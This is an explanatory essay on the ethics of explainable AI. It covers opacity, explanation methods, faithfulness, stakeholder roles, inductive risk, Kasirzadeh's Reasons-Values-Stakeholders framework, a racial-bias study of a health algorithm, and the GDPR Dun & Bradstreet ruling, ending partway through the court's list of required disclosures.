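# Ethical challenges of explainable AI and the values of its stakeholders

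## What AI explanations are, who asks for them and where values enter

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use AI systems to score borrowers, suggest diagnoses, rank job candidates and predict reoffending. Many of these systems run on opaque models, meaning that people cannot readily follow how they get from input to output. The name XAI is fairly recent and usually traces back to a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The need for explanations is older. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that the medical program MYCIN already had an explanation component in the 1970s. MYCIN applied rules that people had written, so it could list the rules behind its advice. Most current models learn patterns from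 data, which makes them much harder to explain.

Whoever explains an AI model has to choose what to explain, in how much detail and to whom. Some of these choices are value judgments about what matters or what is right, so data alone cannot settle them. Stakeholders include the people who build, use, check or regulate the system and those whose lives it affects, and they often want different things.

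A small invented loan model helps to make this concrete. A bank computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in tens of thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €10,000 scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, and the bank refuses her. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. The applicant is the decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns.

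### Why some models are opaque

Anyone who can multiply can check this refusal. A neural network has no such formula. It passes the input through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and transforms the result. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors on a set of examples. Nobody chooses the final weights, and a large network has too many for a person to examine.

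Companies keep commercial models secret to protect their intellectual property, which adds to the problem, but disclosure would not remove it. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan observes that one can in theory trace an input through every step to the output and still have a record too complex to understand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. "Prediction opacity" means that people do not know which real-world patterns the trained model has encoded. "Learning opacity" means that people, even engineers with full access, do not understand how the weights developed during training. They attribute learning opacity to three features of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update feeds into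 the next, and the course of training depends on the particular data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so some opacity may be unavoidable. A refused applicant mainly faces prediction opacity, though Stein and Raidl expect that understanding training better would help with that too.

Opacity becomes an ethical problem because people owe each other reasons for their decisions. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the worry to the human practice of explaining and justifying decisions, so people need to be able to explain the decisions they base on an AI system. A loan officer who can say only that the system rejected the application has not explained the decision.

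### The families of explanation

The simplest remedy is to avoid opaque models. An interpretable model, such as the loan formula or a short decision tree, is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. Sullivan cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for such models because they can be about as accurate as opaque ones, and explanations of opaque models can mislead. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Researchers once considered attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weigh words against each other, inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on this.

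A deployer that keeps an opaque model needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that this addresses the complexity of one system by adding a second complex system.

Much of the research concerns feature attribution, which assesses how much each input contributed to an output, relative to a comparison point. Suppose the bank compares the refused applicant with a typical applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €5,000. The refused applicant's score is 3.5 points below the typical applicant's 6.5. Her smaller income accounts for 2 of those points and her larger debt for 1.5. With an opaque model, nobody can read these contributions off a formula, so they have to be estimated. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to average the difference an input makes when it is added to each possible combination of the other inputs. LIME fits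 a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near one case. For images, a saliency map marks the regions that contributed most.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. With an income of €40,000 and the same debt, the applicant would have scored exactly 5 and received the loan. She would also have received it with her current income and a debt of about €3,300. Both statements are true, and the bank has to choose which to send her. Either one may or may not give her recourse (a way to change a future decision) or contestability (a way to have this one reversed).

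Example-based explanations compare the case with another. The bank might point to an earlier applicant who had the same debt, earned €42,000 and got the loan.

Language models have added another kind of explanation, text that a model writes about itself. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies two forms of it, free-text rationales and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out steps before it answers. The thesis also covers highlights, which are feature attribution applied to words. Its running example shows why researchers wanted more than highlights. A model checks a factual claim against a piece of evidence, and the most important words are "Rodney", "California" and "USA". These words alone don't show that the name in the claim matches the name in the evidence, which helps support the verdict. A sentence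 can easily express that link, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its verdict.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as this applicant's refusal, while a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. The loan formula is a global explanation from which every local one follows. With opaque models, the two can differ. For example, income may matter most across all applicants but hardly at all for one of them. Neither kind necessarily explains the world outside the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict default well from inputs that accompany it without causing it.

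*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) argues that the engineers who design these methods build in their own assumptions about what counts as an explanation, and that these assumptions affect how valid an explanation is in a given field.

### Faithful explanations and merely plausible ones

An explanation can convince people and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible when people find it convincing, and faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the bank had written that it refused the loan because the applicant had only been in her current job a short time. She would probably believe it, since lenders often consider this, but the loan model has no input for time in a job. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when there are legal consequences, such as when a judge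 takes it as an accurate account of how the model predicted whether someone would reoffend.

Faithfulness is hard to test. Asking people to rate explanations does not work, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, although none of the highlights show what led the model to its answer.

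One more direct test is erasure, which means deleting the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Deleting the job history from the refused applicant's file would leave her score at 3, which would show that the letter gave the wrong reason. It is easier to refute an explanation with such tests than to confirm it, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will find some input on which it departs from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

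How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what people want to do with it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this point about attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. Someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model may accept a less exact account than someone with other aims, so the choice of precision depends on values.

Sun adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps users reach their goal. An explanation can have one of these qualities and lack another, and developers have reasons to favour plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training pushes large language models to give plausible explanations of themselves, and that most evaluations reward plausibility while no agreed measure of faithfulness exists. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*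 (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in its own right. A system designed to persuade serves a different goal from that of a user who wants to find out how it works.

### Who asks for explanations

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that calling a system interpretable means little without saying to whom. They distinguish six roles and apply them to several scenarios, including a loan application.

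| Role | In the loan case | What they typically want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The lender's developers, or an outside firm | How the system works inside and where it fails, so that they can improve it |
| Operators | Staff who deal with customers | Whether they are entering the right data, and what to tell the people who decide |
| Executors | Senior staff who set the lending rules | Whether relying on the output leads to good decisions |
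| Decision subjects | The applicant | Why the decision went against her, and how to challenge or change it |
| Data subjects | Earlier applicants whose records trained the model | How the system uses their data, and what deleting it would change |
| Examiners | Financial regulators, an ombudsman | Whether the system follows the rules, and why it produced a past output |

Some of these aims conflict. The applicant wants to know how to improve her score, but the lender worries that applicants who know too much will manipulate theirs, for instance by moving a debt to a relative for a week. An example-based explanation may help her but expose an earlier applicant's finances, so Tomsett and colleagues suggest withholding such explanations from some roles. They also expect the system's owners to decide how much each role sees, which means the applicant's explanation depends on a party whose interests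 may conflict with hers.

The scheme has limitations. One person can hold several roles, and Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor of a medical decision is the doctor or the patient. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that the roles are too coarse and static, and that they conflate what people know with what they need. For example, an auditor may want as much detail as a developer without having the developer's expertise. Kasirzadeh's *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) criticises the list for leaving out ethicists, policymakers and social scientists, and offers a broader framework organised around the three concepts in its title. The six roles are still a useful checklist, mainly because they distinguish the applicant, the loan officer and the regulator instead of treating them all as one "user".

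### Inductive risk: which mistakes matter more

Values enter the loan decision before anyone asks for an explanation, because every lending rule makes mistakes and the bank has to decide which ones to avoid. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of acting on a wrong prediction or accepting a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the bank compares two rules on the same pool of applicants.

| | Refused, but would have repaid | Admitted, but default | Total if a default counts five times | Total if both errors count equally |
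|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 100 | 20 | 200 | 120 |
| Rule B | 40 | 50 | 290 | 90 |

Rule A leads to 30 fewer defaults than rule B but wrongly refuses 60 more people, so it is better only if a default is more than twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. More data would make these counts more exact, but we could not learn from it how bad a default is compared with a wrongful refusal.

The ratio of five to one has a precedent in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a widely used set of 1,000 credit cases. Its cost table assigns 5 to accepting a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one. That ratio may reflect a lender's losses, but a person whom the bank wrongly turned away has little reason to accept it. Even for lenders, a single ratio is crude. *Example Dependent Cost Sensitive Logistic Regression for Credit Scoring* notes that the cost of an error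 varies with the loan's size, term and interest rate.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that decision thresholds are also value-laden, because they reflect how the decision-maker weighs one kind of error against the other. Suppose a model outputs the probability *p* that an applicant will repay a loan, and the lender considers a default *w* times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The expected loss is *w* × (1 − *p*) from approving the applicant and *p* from refusing, so approval is better when *p* exceeds *w* / (*w* + 1). This threshold is about 83 per cent when *w* = 5 and 50 per cent when *w* = 1.

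This matters because most explanations take the threshold for granted. The bank can accurately tell the refused applicant that she scored 3 and needed 5. She would still not know why the threshold was 5 and not 3, which would have got her the loan.

Sullivan connects inductive risk to opacity by asking when scientists may accept that an opaque model explains something about the world. On the view she adopts, a model explains when it captures true statements of the form "if this had been different, that would have been different". Accepting such a statement risks error, and the worse the consequences of an error, the more evidence scientists need. They need stronger external evidence, which independently ties the model to the phenomenon, and better internal assurance that the statements they extract from the model are faithful to how it works. Greater inductive risk therefore calls for more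 transparency, even when the scientists' question stays the same.

Her main illustration compares two neural networks built in roughly the same way. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. The other, by Wang and Kosinski (2018), classifies people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces, and its makers wanted to support a theory about hormones and the origins of sexual orientation. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance matters. The link between facial structure and orientation is scientifically controversial, gay people face discrimination across the world, and earlier theories about reading character from faces were used to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that the face model must meet a much higher standard. When the researchers checked it with saliency maps, they found that it relied heavily on superficial features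 such as make-up and hairstyle, which are weak evidence about hormones.

The argument is convincing for scientific claims, but applying it to a bank requires further argument, because Sullivan sets aside the deployment of models. She also mentions a contrary view from Durán and Formanek, that some high-stakes uses may call for less transparency. They argue that a method with a good enough record of reliability can deserve trust even if nobody can follow it. That may satisfy an executor who cares about the overall error rate, but it is less helpful to a decision subject who wants to know whether the decision about her was wrong.

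### Problems that explanations address and problems that they create

Advocates of XAI hope to solve problems that opacity causes. Their motives, according to Kasirzadeh, include holding algorithms to account, removing discrimination and building trust. Martens and colleagues name five purposes: gaining acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping everyone involved to learn. Gaining acceptance differs from the other purposes because an explanation can achieve it whether or not the system deserves it.

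Explanations can also cause harm, and Martens and colleagues describe seven ways. Even accurate explanations can leak personal data about the people in the training set or give away trade secrets. A card company that tells customers it flagged a payment for being a round sum also teaches fraudsters to avoid round sums. Explanations that nobody wants waste money. Poor explanations can lead people to follow bad advice, or put them off a good system because they cannot make sense of a list of twenty numbers. The remaining harms are manipulation and unfair decisions. Because a decision can be explained in many ways, an organisation can choose the explanations that suit it. For example, a bank whose model uses gender illegally could send out only those counterfactuals that mention income.

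"Fairwashing" means making an unfair model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews the evidence that post hoc explanation methods can be used for this. In experiments on income and reoffending data, Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models for which both SHAP and LIME produced explanations that hid the discrimination, with little loss of accuracy. Later work proved that fairwashing remains possible even when outsiders can observe the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations and does not inspect the model itself.

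An explanation can deceive without containing a false statement. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They showed eight of its predictions to 83 people in three groups. The first group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics, and the third saw all of this plus charts and similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. It included the model's accuracy, 93.7 per cent, but not the fact that predicting a pass for every candidate would have been 94.8 per cent accurate.

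People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, against 69.5 per cent in the other groups, and they trusted it more than those who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people remarked on problems with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two. Ratings of racial fairness rose with more information, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions. The groups were small, and none of them received a relevant explanation, such as a statement that the model used only race and gender, so the experiment cannot show how much a good explanation would have helped.

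## A rejected job applicant: the Reasons, Values, Stakeholders framework

A deployer who wants to give people more useful information than the bar exam experiment did has to know which facts can explain a prediction and what makes an explanation acceptable. The philosopher Kasirzadeh's Reasons, Values, Stakeholders (RVS) framework covers both. The reasons are six kinds of explanation, the values are the judgments people need to assess those explanations, and the stakeholders are the people who assess them.

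Her running example is Nora, an invented applicant who is competent for a job at a company that screens candidates with a deep neural network. The network, trained on past CVs to predict job performance, predicts that Nora would perform badly, and the company rejects her. Nora wants to know the true reason, not just a story that makes sense of what happened.

### Five stages at which to ask why

Kasirzadeh divides the process from past data to Nora's rejection into five stages. Nora can ask "why?" at each stage, because a different choice there might have led to a different prediction.

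1. Training data: whose records did the network learn from, and would a larger or more varied set have taught it something else?
2. Learning process: how did it learn? For example, did it learn from CVs that came with the right answer attached, or look for patterns without any answers?
3. Reasoning style: how does the model get from inputs to a prediction? This depends partly on the loss function, the formula that measures how bad each error is during training.
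4. Representation: which facts about Nora did the company turn into numbers, and how did it measure them?
5. Dependence on her features: which of those numbers caused the prediction, accompanied it, or would have changed it if they had been different?

Most XAI methods explain the model's reasoning style or its dependence on particular features. Kasirzadeh thinks this is too narrow for decisions with serious consequences. Before Nora applied, somebody chose the data, the loss function and the measurements, and those choices contributed to her rejection.

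### Six kinds of explanation and the judgments behind them

Three of the six kinds of explanation concern the system's design, and three concern Nora's features.

A mathematical or optimality explanation refers to the calculations that the system performs and the quantity that its developers chose to minimise or maximise. Kasirzadeh draws on philosophers who argue that some explanations are not causal. For example, a mother cannot share 23 stones equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3, which is a mathematical fact rather than a cause. The loss function, the measure of error that a model minimises, can explain part of Nora's rejection in a similar way. Suppose the company wants people who will stay for at least three years, and three past employees with CVs like Nora's stayed for one, one and ten years. A model that minimises squared error predicts the mean, four years,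 and Nora passes. A model that minimises absolute error predicts the median, one year, and she fails. Both models work correctly, but squaring gives large errors extra weight, so developers who choose between these loss functions are also choosing which errors matter most.

They cannot settle that choice with mathematics alone. The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that no learning algorithm outperforms all others on every problem, so people have to judge whether a given setup suits the task. They also have to judge whether a statistical system should decide at all. The law of large numbers explains why an insurer with many customers can predict its total payouts, but it does not justify a company rejecting Nora because of how similar people behaved. Kasirzadeh contrasts such a rejection with a 2019 speeding case in Rhode Island. The 96-year-old driver was taking his son, who had cancer, to the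 doctor. The judge called the driver "a good man" and dismissed the charge.

She doubts that anyone could teach a neural network to make such a judgment. Her doubt is less convincing now that language models can process a driver's full account. Human discretion also has drawbacks, since biased hiring data come partly from managers' past hunches. But no improvement in the models would settle whether a company may decide in this way.

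A representational explanation refers to the choice of what to measure. Suppose the model has four inputs: Nora's age, her education, her gender and how long she stayed in earlier jobs. By using them, the company assumes that these features exist, that they matter for the job and that numbers can capture them. Suppose also that Nora has overcome great hardship by her own efforts, and that her society thinks this should count in hiring. If the four inputs do not reveal this, even an accurate account of how they led to her rejection will be unacceptable, because the model left out something that should have counted. Explanation methods also carry assumptions, and *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* finds that even small technical changes to a method can considerably alter those assumptions.

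A training data explanation refers to the records from which the model learned. A model trained only on applicants under 24 learns different patterns from one trained on applicants of all ages. People assessing such an explanation have to judge whose records belong in the data and how many are enough. This judgment involves inductive risk too, because a company that accepts the data as sufficient also accepts some wrongful rejections and bad hires.

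Correlational explanations are the simplest of the three that concern features. The company might tell Nora that applicants who spent little time in earlier jobs tend to get low scores. She could easily mistake this correlation for a cause. If the model responds to age, and younger applicants tend to have had shorter jobs, staying longer in her next job would not in itself raise her score. How much this mistake matters depends on what she plans to do with the information.

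Causal and counterfactual explanations identify the features that made a difference, for example that Nora's ethnicity lowered her predicted performance. Kasirzadeh notes that it is controversial whether anyone can intervene on a social category such as race. A researcher can change the name on a CV and see whether the score differs. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) discuss a similar test with patient profiles and warn that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so such tests can underestimate discrimination. If Nora had belonged to another ethnic group, she might also have gone to another school and held other jobs. Deciding which of these differences to include in the test is partly a judgment about what discrimination is.

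For an example-based explanation, the company might point to Aron, whom it hired and who had a very similar CV but had stayed longer in his previous job. Someone has to choose the comparison, and a different choice could give a different impression. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One proposed solution is to use the narrowest group for which there are adequate statistics, but someone still has to decide what is adequate. Kasirzadeh also worries that companies could use easily understood examples to hide the factors that mattered more.

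Aron's case suggests an objection to the framework. His application went through the same network as Nora's, with the same training data and loss function, and he got the job. Facts the two cases share cannot explain their different outcomes. Kasirzadeh claims only that design choices explain an outcome in part, and that the six kinds complement each other. This is a good reply if Nora wants to know why the system rejects people like her, but if she wants to know why Aron got the job and she did not, she needs to know about features.

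Accidents show why the design question is still worth asking. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle and an automatic system kept pushing the nose down in response. The false reading explains the crash, but preventing another one also requires knowing why the designers let the system rely so heavily on one sensor.

### True explanations and acceptable reasons

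Suppose Nora is correctly told that the model rejected her because she is a woman. She can understand and believe this explanation, but Kasirzadeh argues that it is still not a good one if the law or ethics rules out gender as a relevant feature. The company made the mistake at the representation stage, when it let gender count.

The word "reason" can refer to why something happened or to what justifies it. "Because she is a woman" doesn't justify rejecting Nora, but it is very useful to her as an explanation of what happened, and a vaguer one would leave her worse off. It would be a pity if companies concluded from the framework that they should withhold such explanations.

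*From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) develops this use of explanations through a fictional case. A technology company sends an unsuccessful applicant a letter listing the three facts that counted most: she has less than three years of experience in the sector, she went to an all-female college, and she has no coding experience in Java. The college is an obvious proxy, or stand-in, for gender, so the applicant could use the letter to support a discrimination claim. The case resembles a real one, in which Amazon withdrew a recruiting tool that had learned mostly from men's CVs and marked down CVs containing words such as "women's".

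In other cases, the data may describe an unjust society accurately. Fahimi and colleagues borrow Paola Lopez's example of an algorithm that the Austrian employment service designed to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The service offered support only to those with medium chances, between 25 and 66 per cent. Being a woman, having care responsibilities and not having European citizenship all lowered a person's predicted chances. These predictions may well have been right about the labour market. Withholding help from the people with the lowest chances was a further choice, and someone with other values could have used the same predictions to argue for giving those people more help.

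Fahimi and colleagues think the company in the hiring case can fix its system, for instance by adding synthetic CVs to balance the data, whereas biases that mirror society require political change. They acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear-cut. It also seems to depend more on law than on data. Records from a male-dominated industry may be just as accurate as records from the Austrian labour market, but Fahimi and colleagues classify the hiring case as a departure from reality because anti-discrimination law does not allow gender to influence hiring.

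### Health costs as a measure of medical need

A harmful choice of measurement can be much harder to notice and object to than an explanation's mention of gender. As an example, Kasirzadeh cites Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019), *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

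The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

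The discrepancy arose because the programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But because the hospital treated cost as a measure of need, accurate predictions made Black patients look healthier than they were.

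To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on both sides were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would enrol automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race as an input. The models differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

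| What the model predicted | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predicted reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. A health system could defend the first model if it wants to control spending or the last if it wants to reach the sickest patients, and comparing the models' accuracy can't determine which aim is right.

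The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The study also bears on combining statistics with human judgment. Doctors saw patients' records as well as their scores, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that is not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9 per cent. In this case, the choice of what to predict mattered much more than the doctors' discretion.

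Even a perfectly faithful feature attribution might have shown a patient only that her low past spending had kept her score down, not that spending was a poor measure of her needs. The case supports Kasirzadeh's argument for explaining design as well as features. It also shows that her categories overlap. She discusses the case under representation, but her training data explanations also cover the choice of target, so an auditor could file the same fault under either.

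Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that some outputs need a "socio-structural" explanation, one that refers to the institutions and norms that shaped the data. In the health case, this would include unequal access to care. They also describe a hypothetical hiring model that favours men for executive jobs. An attribution correctly shows that a man's ten years of leadership experience added 0.4 to his score and a woman's seven years added only 0.2 to hers, but it omits the penalty of 0.1 for each year of a career gap. Of the women, 40 per cent have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10 per cent of the men, whose gaps average one year. Averaged over all applicants of each sex, the penalty is 0.10 for women and 0.01 for men. The socio-structural explanation for this difference is that society expects women to do most of the childcare.

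An explanation that includes the labour market's expectations about childcare can suggest remedies that an attribution would not, such as a human review whenever a career gap is the main reason for a low ranking. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that such explanations require sociological expertise and are not always useful. They are also harder to test, because an auditor can remove the career gap from a CV and run the model again but cannot remove those expectations from the labour market.

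### Zednik's mapping and the "normativity thinkers"

The framework is partly a response to Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which matched XAI methods to the six stakeholder roles described by Tomsett and colleagues. Zednik adapted David Marr's scheme for explaining how minds and brains process information. The scheme separates four questions about a system, which Zednik applies to a model that assesses loan risk.

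| Question | Who mainly asks it | An answer in the loan case | Methods that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Operators | Which risk value it gives for which inputs | Heatmaps of the important inputs, LIME |
| Why does it do that? | Executors, examiners, decision subjects and data subjects | Which facts about applicants the risk value tracks, such as low income | The same methods, if people can recognise what they highlight |
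| How does it do it? | Creators | Which categories it has formed internally, perhaps something like "foolhardy" | Feature detectors, diagnostic classifiers |
| Where does it do it? | Creators, and sometimes examiners and data or decision subjects | Which hardware, or which country, processes the data | Feature detectors, in some cases |

Feature detectors are parts of a network that respond to one recognisable thing and influence the output. In a network that generated pictures of churches, researchers found the units responsible for trees and could remove the trees by switching those units off. A diagnostic classifier is a second network that uses the first network's internal activity to test a guess about what information the first network holds.

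For Zednik, answering a why-question means showing which regularity in the world the system has picked up. He gives the well-known and probably apocryphal example of a network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but had actually learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. A heatmap would have highlighted the clouds. He concludes that XAI is well equipped to answer the questions stakeholders are most likely to ask.

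Kasirzadeh's first objection is that the mapping covers what people need to know but leaves out the values by which they judge it. Suppose a heatmap of Nora's application highlights her gender, and women at this company did get lower performance ratings in the past. The heatmap answers the why-question in Zednik's sense, because it identifies the regularity that the system tracks. Nora can still ask why the company should be allowed to use that regularity. The objection is slightly unfair to Zednik, whose examiners do look for discrimination, for instance against people born abroad. But he takes the standard for discrimination as given and treats the examiners' task as finding out what the system has learned.

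His mapping also contains a value judgment. He thinks it reasonable that data protection law entitles applicants to learn which factors counted but not how the system calculated the result, because their data belong to them and the system's internal workings belong to the provider. Many applicants would disagree with this division.

The second objection is that the six roles leave out critics such as ethicists and social scientists. Kasirzadeh adds them as "normativity thinkers", who examine the values and assumptions behind a system. Nora can complain about her own rejection, but she cannot easily find out whether the training data under-represent women or whether past ratings measure performance fairly. The health-cost researchers are a good example of the added role. They worked independently of the manufacturer and questioned the choice of target, which someone checking only the accuracy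 of cost predictions could have approved. They could be called examiners, but Tomsett and colleagues define examiners as people whose task is to audit or investigate a system.

Adding experts does not guarantee that they represent the people a system affects. An ethicist the company hired may share its priorities, and two independent ethicists may disagree. Kasirzadeh wants affected people to shape the assessment because they usually have far less power over a system than its designers do, but she does not explain how to give them that influence.

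### Conflicts between stakeholders and the missing tests

The framework's main weakness is that it has no rule for settling disagreements. Suppose the company thinks the worst error is a bad hire and Nora thinks it is a wrongful rejection. RVS helps them see that they disagree about values and at which stage the disagreement affects the model, but it does not help them decide whose view should prevail, or whether to vote, compromise or leave the matter to a regulator. Kasirzadeh presents the framework as a way to start a conversation, so the missing rule is more a limit on its scope than a mistake, although only the company can end that conversation whenever it likes.

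*A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023) asked candidates, recruiters and company representatives how they would like a system to explain its job matches. Candidates preferred short texts that let them judge a match quickly, while company representatives preferred charts. Recruiters wanted longer texts, which gave them talking points to convince both candidates and companies. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that the study had only six participants and that preferences also varied considerably within each group. A stakeholder's role is therefore only a rough guide to the explanation they want.

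Differences over format are fairly easy to resolve, since one system can show text to candidates and charts to managers. Conflicts over the hiring decision are harder, because the system cannot both hire Nora and reject her. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) comes closer to addressing these. It draws on 40 interviews about a system that suggests candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. The interviewees were recruiters, other agency staff, jobseekers and client companies. The study also treats the agency itself as a stakeholder, whose values the others may not share.

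*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) proposes a way to display which values are close together and which are in tension, and suggests how to communicate them to different stakeholders. This makes the trade-offs easier to discuss, but people still have to decide which trade-offs to make.

For consequential decisions, Kasirzadeh wants to start from all six explanations and shorten the list only with sufficient justification, though she thinks an app that sorts dog photographs by breed for fun may not need them. She does not specify who judges the justification. If the company judges it, it has an incentive to drop the explanations that would embarrass it.

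Later work has mostly extended the framework's ideas in theory. Kasirzadeh co-wrote two of the main examples, one on socio-structural explanations and one on diagnosing bias. State and Fahimi's *Careful Explanations* cites the framework among earlier work for a feminist approach to XAI, which is concerned with whether explanations reinforce existing power relations or help people challenge them.

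Kasirzadeh also proposed testing whether people rate an explanation differently when they know which values the designers assumed. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but researchers could adapt the design used in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). In that study, participants reviewed an AI system's decisions about applicants and then reported whether they thought the system was fair across genders. They could also give reasons for disagreeing with it, such as irrelevant features in the explanations or unfair decisions. In the new experiment, researchers could tell half of the participants what the designers had counted as success and which errors they had most wanted to avoid, then compare the two groups' ratings.

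## A refused phone contract: what European law makes credit scorers explain

A company that turns someone down has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing explanation, so disclosure depends largely on what the law requires. In the European Union, the duty to explain comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation does not define this phrase, and courts and authorities have disagreed about how much information it requires. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from the refusal of a phone contract for €10 a month.

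### A good score and a refusal

The judgment calls the customer CK. A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with her because an automated assessment by the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

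Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing, and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Neither explained why the phone operator thought she could not afford €10 a month. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information, or at least a proper statement of why it could not. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected CK's application, saying the company had already done enough.

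CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court. To enforce the earlier ruling, the judges had to know exactly what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over, so they appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
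- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same number of points

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the company would have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

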